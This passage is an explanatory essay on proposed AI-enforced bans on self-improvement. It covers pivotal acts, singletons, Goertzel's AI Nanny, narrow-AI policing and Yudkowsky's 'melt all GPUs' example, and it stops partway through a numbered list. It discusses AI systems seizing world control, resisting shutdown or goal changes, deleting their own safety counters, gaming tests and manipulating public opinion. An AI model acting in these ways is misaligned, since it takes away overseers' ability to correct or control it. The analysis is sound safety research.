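# Pivotal acts and AI-enforced bans on unauthorised self-improvement

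## What an AI-enforced ban on self-improvement is

An AI-enforced ban on self-improvement is a proposed rule against building AI systems that build better AI systems, in which an AI does much of the work of finding and stopping violators. Some versions consist of one decisive intervention against every rival project, while others call for policing that lasts decades or continues indefinitely. Nobody has built such an enforcer. The closest things so far are voluntary company policies and proposals for ordinary legislation, both of which depend on human managers and officials.

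The ban targets recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Its supporters fear that the process could end in superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, before anyone has solved alignment. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its designers or users intend. People might be unable to correct or switch off an unaligned superintelligence, so the proposals try to keep anyone from creating one.

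### Why stopping most projects is not enough

Most regulations still work when some people break them. A limit on factory emissions achieves most of its benefit at 95 per cent compliance, because each factory adds only part of the total harm. But a single violation of a ban on self-improvement could be enough to start a runaway process.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance per year of starting such a process. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A regulator who closes fifteen of the projects reduces this to about 23 per cent, but over ten years the remaining five still carry a risk of about 92 per cent. Independence is a crude assumption, since a near miss at one project might make the others more careful, but closing three quarters of the projects would still mostly delay such a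 process rather than prevent it.

Voluntary restraint has the same problem. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing view among the leading developers that progress might soon have to slow, but also a conviction that no lab could slow down alone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. A company that stopped for a year would probably just fall behind its competitors.

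Smaller companies are also working on recursive self-improvement. Sakana AI, a Tokyo firm, has opened a laboratory for it and presents its limited computing resources as a useful design constraint. Its announcement is promotional, and a result such as a training algorithm that a language model devised in 2024 is a single improvement, still some way from a self-improvement loop. But if the approach worked, an enforcer that monitored only the largest data centres could miss it.

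### When self-improvement sustains itself

AI can help to build AI without causing a runaway, in which each gain in capability makes the next one come sooner. If the first doubling of some measure of capability takes twelve months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third a little under seven. The series adds up to 48 months, so in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years, though real systems would hit some physical limit first. If each doubling instead took a third longer than the last (twelve months, sixteen, then about twenty-one), progress would slow down even though AI was still helping to build its successors. Researchers have begun to model which of these patterns is more likely, including Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who presented a paper on the question in July 2026 for METR, a nonprofit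 in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.

Figures for individual tasks or for one researcher's output, even if correct, do not show how much faster the models themselves improve. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, calculated that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming each line of code was as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree.

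AI systems can also improve themselves with different degrees of autonomy, so a ban has to specify the degree at which it begins. A September 2026 preprint by Chinese researchers, summarised in UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, divided AI systems into five levels. Humans direct most of the development at the lowest level, while a system at the highest level improves its own method of improvement. One experimental system had slightly raised the benchmark results of a 30-billion-parameter language model over four cycles. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubted that this pointed to full self-improvement. He said that programs that improve through feedback are decades old, and that conducting research, designing hardware and testing results in the real world are much harder.

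### Power and permanence

An enforcer that could stop every project on Earth would hold a great deal of power. The usual term for the extreme case is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Bostrom's note *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain.

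A singleton could be an AI that had undergone runaway self-improvement, or a world government with very strong means of surveillance and control. According to the *Singleton* entry on the forum LessWrong, it need not manage everything and could allow many forms of organisation beneath it. An AI that blocked self-improvement and left the rest of politics alone would fit the definition only in part. It would need much of a singleton's power to suppress threats, but would use its power of control only over a narrow area. Whether it would stay within that area is a separate worry.

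One way to reach such a position is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A company or state with that lead could impose a ban without anyone else's consent. Governments could achieve a similar result by pooling their authority, without any single party needing such a lead.

Lock-in occurs when a rule, value or distribution of power becomes very hard to change for a very long time. A successful indefinite ban is lock-in by design, but it risks locking in other things too, such as the position of whoever controlled the enforcer when the ban began.

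### Three ways to impose a ban

The simplest plan is a single act that stops rivals. For example, a laboratory a few months ahead of the field might have an AI that is very good at breaking into computers but cannot improve itself, and use it to disable every competitor's machines in one night. People often use Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" loosely for plans like this. The competitors would still have their staff and knowledge, so the act must either do damage that takes a very long time to repair or delay them long enough for a more durable measure to be put in place.

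A standing AI enforcer is meant to make a ban on self-improvement last. It might monitor data centres, chip factories and network traffic around the clock, and shut down any training run that its rules forbid. No person would have to order each shutdown, which avoids the delays and bargaining of human enforcement but also removes a chance for someone to notice a mistake.

Under a treaty, governments impose the ban. They might agree to register every large cluster of AI chips and to admit one another's inspectors. Human inspectors could do all the monitoring, or the signatories could jointly build an AI to monitor compliance, with no single signatory able to control it alone. This AI might be technically identical to a private company's enforcer, but it would differ in who authorised it and who could change its instructions.

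Any of these plans could impose a temporary ban or an indefinite one. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain research whenever one of its models fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and notifies the other developers. The Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it, is indefinite. It would keep the prohibition in place until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and strong public support for doing it, so the prohibition would never end if either condition were never met.

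The other distinction is whether the ban covers everyone or exempts the enforcer's owner. A laboratory that disables its rivals and keeps running its own self-improving system has created a monopoly. But under a universal ban, nobody may improve the enforcer, so it stays the same while people who want to evade it keep learning. Its operators would therefore have an honest reason to ask for an exemption, which would be hard to distinguish from a dishonest one.

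### Five questions for any proposal

The plans differ so much in tone and detail that it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. What does the ban forbid? The rule that an enforcer applies, including its exceptions, is its mandate. It might cover any use of AI in AI research, or any system above some level of ability, or any training run above a compute threshold, which is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI.
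2. Who enforces it? The enforcer may be an AI acting alone or an institution that uses AI and keeps the final decision. It has to detect violations as well as stop them, and different parties might hold those two jobs.
3. Who can grant exceptions? Self-improvement is unsanctioned only when the authority behind the ban has not permitted it. Whoever gives permission thus decides who may build the most powerful systems.
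4. What ends it? The exit condition can be a date, an event or a decision. Someone must also judge whether an event has happened, and may have an interest in the answer.
5. What happens if the mandate is wrong? Its drafters may have made it too narrow to stop a dangerous project or so broad that it blocks medical software. A company can rewrite a bad policy. A powerful AI that protects its own instructions may not let anyone rewrite them.

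Drawing the line is already hard for people with access to the evidence. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An enforcer would need to settle such a case without the developer's cooperation. It would also have to allow for the possibility that an AI had raised its test scores by exploiting flaws in the tests, a problem acknowledged in the Chinese preprint.

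Amodei's latest proposal is a useful test case for the questions, though it would only slow self-improvement, which is much milder than banning it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account, reports that in an essay of 30 November 2026 he asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself and exempts safety work. Under the proposed law, the state would enforce the wait, which would expire for each model in turn unless a qualified agency extended it. The proposal's main weakness is the possibility of error or abuse. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold this power. The objection would be harder to answer if the enforcer were an AI,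 because a government can at least replace an official.

### Why the question is practical now

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported reaching warning levels for AI research by AI. Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through AI-assisted research. That judgement rested on expected future models, and Anthropic did not think that its newest released model qualified (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released externally at the "High" level for self-improvement (quoted by thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models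 had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), and METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate is fragile. It drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The gains came mainly from AI assisting human researchers, who remain in control, rather than from a self-sustaining loop, and Amodei wrote on 30 November that current AI cannot yet build its successor unaided. But METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, though it had limited confidence in this finding (quoted by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

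On 28 July 2026, after a run of hacking incidents involving AI agents, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported, and their number soon passed 1,200. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities* stressed that they did not call for a stop or a pause, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, likewise read the request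 as preparation for later coordination. This aim is far more modest than an AI-enforced ban, but a government that wanted to hold every laboratory to a slower pace would need ways to detect and stop violations, as would the enforcer of a ban.

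## Goertzel's AI Nanny: a global enforcer with an end date

Yudkowsky imagined a single AI that polices everyone else long before he wrote about pivotal acts. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called it the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network. A superintelligence would act as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. People could do nearly anything with the matter they owned, but attempts to harm others would fail. If you tried to turn your property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, for example, you would get an "illegal operation" error.

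He worried about a future in which every advanced AI founds its own community under its own rules. If attack is easier than defence, an aggressive community will eventually take over those that cannot resist it. If defence is easier, nobody can rescue people whose rulers torture them. A Sysop would prevent both. It would also restrict AI development, for example by stopping anyone from creating an AI on a home computer to torment it, but only as a by-product of protecting individuals.

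The Sysop has no end date and no ceiling on its intelligence. Yudkowsky let the AI decide whether becoming a Sysop was a good idea. He also rejected safety measures that rely on an AI having limited intelligence, because he expected them to fail in the long term. Ten years later, Ben Goertzel proposed a global enforcer that depends on limited intelligence and would give up power on a set date.

### Goertzel's argument

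In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a powerful but limited artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to change the world in ways people cannot predict, until humanity had worked out how to make it go well.

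The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor all this and head off disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would predictably bring about a good Singularity.
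5. Permanent or very long-term limits on new technology are undesirable.

The last claim is a value judgement, and Goertzel calls the others likely rather than certain. Taken literally, the first conflicts with his proposal, since the Nanny itself would hold technology back. He presumably means that people cannot hold technology back without help.

He also thought the alternatives were worse. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested giving up only selected dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this. Bill Joy, a critic of advanced technology, wanted to give up far more, but Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity. Yudkowsky's plan was to build a reliably benevolent superintelligence, but nobody knew how.

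### What the Nanny could do

Goertzel describes the Nanny as mildly superhuman, but he also suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which would not be a mild difference. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, class such a system as a form of superintelligence. This matters because much of the case for the Nanny rests on its being limited.

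The Nanny would connect to surveillance systems online and in the physical world. It would control a very large number of robots and have links to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. With these it could presumably lock a laboratory's doors, stop its deliveries and send machines to dismantle its computers. When critics asked how it would notice someone building a smarter AI, Goertzel compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps.

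Goertzel saw two conceivable ways to put the Nanny in charge. One party could install it without asking anyone else, which would be close to a pivotal act, or the most powerful governments could install it by cooperating more closely than they did in 2011. He expected surveillance technology to spread anyway, for more ordinary reasons.

### The seven built-in goals

The Nanny would have explicit goals and choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel lists seven goals but stresses that the list is only a sketch.

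1. A strong inhibition against modifying its preprogrammed goals. This should stop the Nanny from drifting into goals of its own, such as becoming a dictator. Goertzel argues that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to swap them for others. That seems right as far as it goes, but the inhibition protects a badly written goal as firmly as a good one.

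2. A strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence. Without it, the Nanny might start the very process it exists to prevent. Its other goals pull the other way. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, explain that an AI may try to improve itself in order to achieve its goals more effectively, even if its designers never intended this. "Rapidly" is also a loose word over two centuries. If some measure of capability grew by 1 per cent a year, it would increase sevenfold in 200 years, and at 2 per cent more than fiftyfold. Yudkowsky had described a more measurable limit in 2001: a counter that halts self-improvement once a system that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day has made 50,000 without its programmers' approval. He admitted that it could miss a takeoff that consisted of better improvements rather than more of them, and that an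 AI able to inspect its own code might delete the counter as a bug unless its goals gave it a reason to keep it.

3. A duty to hand over the world, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself. This is the exit condition, and it should keep a temporary guardian from becoming a permanent ruler. Goertzel picked the number for convenience. He is inconsistent about whether it is a deadline or a fixed term. "Within" would allow an early handover, but when asked what would happen if people solved the problem after 20 years, he accepted that they would have to wait another 180.

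4. A mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers. This one makes the wait bearable. Goertzel's answer to people impatient for the Singularity is that they will not die in the meantime. It also gives the Nanny a role in medicine and much of the economy, well beyond enforcing a ban.

5. A duty to block any new technology that could stop it from achieving its other goals. Here is the ban itself, although it never mentions self-improving AI. A more capable AI is covered because it could overpower the Nanny. So, arguably, is a good way of hiding from surveillance.

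6. A strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. The aim is to stop the Nanny from pursuing good ends by monstrous means. But nobody votes. The Nanny predicts what people would think, and a measure that 40 per cent of them would hate could presumably go ahead.

7. A mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals. This allows some correction without letting anyone rewrite the goals. Suppose the Nanny blocks research on brain implants because enhanced people might outwit it. A critic could argue that the drafters never meant the ban to reach so far, and the Nanny would have to consider the argument. But if the drafters did mean it and were wrong, the critic would have nothing to appeal to.

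Goertzel concedes that the Nanny might also misread the duty to be open-minded. He recommends getting a feel for how the system behaves before giving it much power. This would catch some mistakes, but perhaps not those that appear only once it runs the world. He replies only "Oops" to the complaint that someone might spot a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo.

### A delay, or a ban for ever

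Goertzel returned to the idea in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity occurred in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people, or human-level AIs, had given up trying to bring it about. Goertzel offers the Nanny as one plausible way this might happen. Its builders might design it to delay the Singularity until humanity better understood how to carry it out well, or to prevent it forever.

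Goertzel gives the same reason for wanting a Nanny, whether temporary or eternal: protection against the destructive potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Which kind people prefer depends on what they expect to follow a temporary one. Goertzel hopes for a future in which some copies of him merge with vastly more powerful minds, so a permanent ban would rule out most of what he values. The "Terrans" he describes in his 2011 essay (the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's name for people who put humanity's continued existence above everything else) would have little reason to want an end date. Goertzel's own argument supports only the delay, because an eternal ban contradicts his fifth premise. The 2012 paper predicts that people might choose the eternal version but does not recommend it.

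The engineering difference could be as small as deleting the handover mandate. LessWrong's entry on the idea also includes an intermediate version, a Nanny that steps down when predetermined conditions are met rather than on a set date. With a set date, the handover could come before anyone is ready. A condition such as "when humanity understands how to do this safely" allows as much time as necessary, but someone has to judge whether it has been met.

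Goertzel recognises that 200 years might pass without a solution. He suggests that people could then launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. Enough renewals would turn the delay into a permanent ban. The mandate as he wrote it also does not let the Nanny wait, so it would have to hand over control in year 200 even if every candidate looked dangerous.

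### Choosing the successor

For most of its term, the Nanny has to treat a more intelligent AI as a threat, and at the end it has to give one control of the world. These duties don't strictly contradict each other, since ceding control is one of the goals the ban protects. But someone must build the successor while the Nanny is still in charge, and an AI capable of taking over in year 200 would probably have been just as capable in year 199. Blocking all such work would leave the Nanny with no successor, so it has to allow some and decide which projects are legitimate.

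Goertzel expects 200 years of research and development under the Nanny's protection, so he must have some permitted work in mind. But his only stated requirement for the successor is that it be more intelligent. If taken literally, this would allow an AI that a criminal gang had trained in secret. The Nanny could reject that AI because it might bring back disease or because most people would object, but it could raise similar doubts about any candidate. A Nanny that gave enough weight to the ban could keep rejecting successors forever without changing any of its goals.

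The Nanny would also be a poor judge of its successor. The comparison with the chimps holds while the Nanny is supervising people, but at the handover it is less intelligent than the successor, and the limit on its own intelligence prevents it from catching up. A successor that intended to ignore human interests might pass every test the Nanny could devise.

After two centuries without disease or scarcity, a strong majority might prefer to keep the Nanny. Its inhibition against unpopular actions would then conflict with its handover mandate, and Goertzel does not say which takes priority.

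Ranking the goals and having a human body certify the successor would remove much of the conflict, since the Nanny would only have to check the certificate. But whoever controlled the certificate would in effect choose the next ruler of the world. Asked about a similar danger, that the developers might build in a secret override, Goertzel answers that they have a reason not to, because others who suspected one might capture and torture them for the password. He adds that an open, international and democratic development process would make an override less likely. A certification key would need the same protection for 200 years.

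### Does a safe Nanny require solving alignment first?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the best-known objection in a 2012 paper for the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. According to LessWrong, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that reliably benefits people. If they are right, the Nanny cannot provide much extra time for alignment research, because most of that research must be done before a safe Nanny can be built.

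The list of goals supports them. The Nanny's designers must state the goals in terms that a machine will interpret as intended, and make sure that a machine much more intelligent than they are keeps to those goals when they can no longer check its work or stop it. That is a large part of the alignment problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences, which might alter people's brains to give them desires that are easy to satisfy. The Nanny's goals could fail in the same way. It could comply with the rule about majority opposition by manipulating opinion until nobody objected, and it could abolish involuntary death by making people willing to die.

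Goertzel had already rejected a stronger claim, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. He says that keeping goals intact through radical self-modification is a very thorny problem, which a Nanny avoids by staying roughly as it is. He adds that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves uncertainty that is almost surely irreducible. The first point is convincing, but the second supports his case less than he thinks, because a Nanny as far above us as we are above apes would already bring plenty of that uncertainty. Neither point resolves Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection, since they can agree that the Nanny is easier to build and still hold that it needs most of the same solutions.

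In reply to the worry that "nannifying" an AGI is hard, Goertzel says the difficulty depends on how the AGI works. He thinks it would probably be manageable in a system with explicitly stated goals, such as OpenCog, MicroPsi or LIDA (three AGI designs of the time). It might be much harder in one that copied the human brain and whose designers only weakly understood its inner workings. An AI that gets its goals from the training of a large neural network seems closer to the harder case. Even with explicit goals, a designer who writes a rule against involuntary death still has to get the machine to interpret "involuntary" correctly.

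Goertzel argues more convincingly that the Nanny only has to be better than the alternatives, even if it isn't safe. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Pitt thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uncontrolled race had a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a Nanny had a 20 per cent chance. The Nanny would be the better choice, though still a terrifying one. But Goertzel offers no estimates of this kind. He and Pitt also deny that the only choices are throttling AGI development and plunging recklessly ahead, so the Nanny would have to be better than some gentler options as well.

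On balance, the objection succeeds against the Nanny Goertzel described. His design avoids the very hard problem of keeping goals stable under radical self-improvement, but it gives the system control of the world while most of the other problems remain unsolved.

### A Nanny made of narrow AI

One response is to make the enforcer less intelligent. Turchin and colleagues accept that an enforcer as clever as Goertzel's would raise the same control problems as any other strong AI, and they describe three weaker kinds. The simplest is a distributed surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a universal ban on self-improving systems. The second is a large neural network, built by an international project, whose abilities come from a huge store of data and ready-made solutions. (They also mention running a human mind at high speed on computers as an "AI king", which they admit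 would be controversial.) The third is an "AI police", a network of narrow AIs, each competent only in its own domain, that together watch for self-improving AI and other dangers.

All of these need a way to gain worldwide authority. Turchin and colleagues think a Nanny may require a world government, which is unlikely to form peacefully under present conditions. One might form if a country gained an overwhelming military advantage, or if a disaster (their example is an AI-based computer virus that wrecks infrastructure) led most countries to give up their sovereignty to the United Nations.

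In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin develops the military route. An intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the US National Security Agency or its Chinese counterpart, would use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The agency might use it to locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or plan a first strike that the enemy could not answer. The superpower could then force its rivals to accept inspections and set up the AI police everywhere. Turchin expects any such advantage to last a year at most, leaving little time to do this. He calls the plan "dangerous but realistic".

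The narrow version avoids part of Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection. A program that flags suspicious electricity use at a data centre needs no theory of human welfare, and its operators don't have to worry that it will reinterpret its mandate. If it makes a mistake, they can correct or replace it. Narrow AI might well be enough for enforcement that only involves watching large, visible facilities.

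It is less clear that narrow AI could enforce the whole ban. Someone who invents a more efficient way to train an AI may need only modest hardware, and the enforcer would have to understand what the new program could do to recognise the danger. That takes something close to general expertise in AI research. Defining what is banned is a further difficulty. Turchin and colleagues hope for a "Goldilocks" level at which the enforcer is clever enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. They do not show that such a level exists, and an enforcer at that level would have to keep working as people got better at evading it.

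The operators would also face constant pressure to make the police smarter. In discussing a related proposal for superintelligent but narrow tools, Turchin and colleagues cite the writer Gwern's argument that tools tend to become agents because agents are more efficient. The same could happen here. Each time an illegal project slipped through, the operators would have a good reason to link the narrow systems and let them plan and act on their own. After enough upgrades, they would have something like Goertzel's Nanny, and the original objection would apply again.

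The rest of the alignment problem lies with the operators. A narrow system has no goals of its own to restrain it, so its operators could use it to search for dissidents as easily as for illegal AI projects. Goertzel at least tried to build the end of the ban into the enforcer itself, whereas an AI police force would have no mandate to step down and would stay in place until the government running it decided to switch it off.

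## Yudkowsky's pivotal act: using a limited AI to stop rival projects

Goertzel's Nanny has to govern for up to two centuries, judge hard cases and pick its own successor. Yudkowsky's later plan requires much less of an AI. It would do one enormous job for the people who built it, giving them enough time to solve alignment properly. He calls such a job a pivotal act.

### What counts as a pivotal act

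Yudkowsky explained the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website he was filling with background reading on alignment. Few people seem to have used it until late 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation he co-founded, published a series of his debates with other researchers. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market might do a lot of good, but neither qualifies, because another laboratory could still build an unaligned superintelligence.

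In the most detailed positive example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that one day gives each of them about 27 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would be working much faster than everyone else, and Yudkowsky thinks this changes their chances enough to count as pivotal. He also lists making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive, and preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, preferably only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be a borderline case.

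Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should not. His example is a researcher who wants an AI safety grant and writes about truck drivers losing their jobs to robots because that paper is easy to finish. If challenged, the researcher can say that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each link may be real, but Yudkowsky wants the term to exclude the paper because it is only one small input among thousands.

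Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up. Red aces stand for good superintelligences and black aces for bad ones. A card that changed the aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. The deck also holds a joker that stops anyone from ever drawing an ace, which he says would be enormously significant but not necessarily good. An indefinite ban on superintelligence is such a joker, so it would not automatically be a pivotal act in his sense.

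The definition of "pivotal" has changed once. Until November 2021, it also covered events that destroy the world. A commenter pointed out that destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so a question such as "How hard are pivotal acts?" had two very different answers. With Yudkowsky's agreement, the commenter rewrote the page on 16 November to limit the term to good events and call the bad ones "existential catastrophes". The new text attributes the change to usage among "AI alignment researchers", though one reader suspected this meant about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office.

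Common usage has since narrowed further. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people were applying the term to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, noticed that many took it to mean using an AGI to take over the world. Andrew Critch used it to mean forcibly shutting down all other AI projects, and criticises such plans for the reactions they would provoke. Critch's meaning is the most relevant to a ban on self-improvement, but it covers only part of Arbital's list.

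### Why the AI should be limited

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act starts from how little time the leading developer would have before others caught up. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. A year earlier he had told Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that even in the best case, the period when only a few actors have AGI would last between three months and two years. Amodei's estimate of the gaps between leading American companies suggests the shorter end of that range. Yudkowsky argues that voluntary restraint by all the powerful actors would only postpone the danger, because chips and published algorithms would keep improving until weaker actors caught up. To remove the danger, the whole world would have to stop progress in both hardware and software.

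These figures are guesses, but the claim that the ability will spread seems sound. The case for a pivotal act depends more on how likely an AGI is to kill everyone. Yudkowsky believes that one built with current techniques almost certainly would. Someone who put the risk at 5 per cent would have far less reason to disable other people's laboratories, and might fear doing so more than the AGI.

Yudkowsky considers two kinds of AI that developers could try to build before the deadline. One is a "sovereign", an AI whose goals are exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so it can run everything without human correction. He thinks human values are far too complicated to get right on a first attempt. The other is a "corrigible" AI, which does not share all our values but lets people correct it or switch it off. He thinks this is less hopeless, though we cannot yet do it. Almost any goal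 gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot pursue the goal afterwards, and MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without actively seeking it.

A corrigible AI becomes more plausible if its job is limited. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a machine that has to paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. The Arbital page also gives two reasons why a task-based AGI might be safer than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they mean by an ambiguous instruction, provided it notices the ambiguity. Its tasks can also be finished once and for all, within limited space and time and with limited effort.

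This is a good argument for limiting what the AI tries to do, but an AI with limited aims would not necessarily have limited abilities. *AGI Ruin* compares limiting those abilities to building a car that can drive if it is painted red but not if it is painted blue. Whatever the system learns about driving works for both colours, and an AI that could carry out one vast engineering project could probably carry out many others. The builders therefore have to make a very capable machine that keeps to its assigned task. Still, they do not have to teach it the whole of human ethics, so the task-limited AI does seem the easier of the two to build.

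If the AI's makers succeed, it performs an act that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI, and they can then work without a deadline. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that completed such an act with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He says that he would gladly take better odds, but that the hard part is getting any survivors at all.

### The strawberry and the melted chips

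Yudkowsky has long used a task that sounds small to indicate how much power and precision a pivotal act would need. The AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else.

Each part of the task tests something different. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that did it would have to invent a great deal of biotechnology. Its makers would have shown that they could direct that ability towards a goal they had chosen. And if the AI took no further action, such as seizing more laboratories to make sure the copy was perfect, they would have shown that it stops when told.

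Critics find the test unnatural. One doubted that training could produce a sophisticated mind that wants only one thing and halts once it is done, since the habits of thought it used to produce the first strawberry would tend to lead it to make another. The critic also noted that an AI with good values might well fail, because roughly 1.8 people die every second and it would have to stand by despite being able to help. This second objection is right, but the test is meant for an obedient AI rather than a good one. Still, the objection suggests that copying the strawberry could be harder than aligning an AI well enough for humanity to survive.

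"Nothing else" cannot be literal either, since the machine will at least warm the air. A defender took it to mean that the AI must not steer events in the wider world, and suggested filling a room, or a football stadium if necessary, with everything the AI needs. This reading makes the task coherent, but copying a strawberry in a closed space is much less demanding than stopping rival projects, because their developers can hide or hire lawyers and the AI would have to act in the wider world to stop them.

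In Yudkowsky's other example, which takes place in the open world, the AI designs microscopic self-replicating machines that spread through the air and melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train most large AI systems. He says this is not his plan. The machines would have to find every GPU on Earth without harming people or vital infrastructure, and he thinks aligning an AI to do this would be needlessly difficult. He had an easier act in mind when he spoke to Ngo, but didn't disclose it because every pivotal act he knew of was politically unacceptable. He uses "melt all GPUs" as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires, and when people are appalled by it, he can answer that he doesn't intend to do it.

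Yudkowsky uses the stand-in to test proposals for aligning AI. He asks whether each would work on a system powerful enough to shut down all the world's GPUs, and finds that many fail immediately. But the stand-in also makes his own position hard to assess, because a critic who shows that melting GPUs would be reckless learns nothing about the undisclosed alternative. Secrecy may be prudent if the real plan is dangerous, but it leaves others with little reason to believe the plan would work.

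### Could a weaker act be enough?

It would be convenient if some modest, safe AI could stop all the dangerous projects. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that nothing like this exists. He calls such an imaginary act a "pivotal weak act". A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe, but it won't prevent another company from building an AGI six months later. His reasons for thinking that anything strong enough must be dangerous can be put in five steps:

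1. People cannot stop every rival project now, because the rivals are about as capable as they are and do not want to stop.
2. An AI that succeeds must therefore find a plan that people could not have found.
3. People will be unable to work out all the consequences of that plan in advance. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field.
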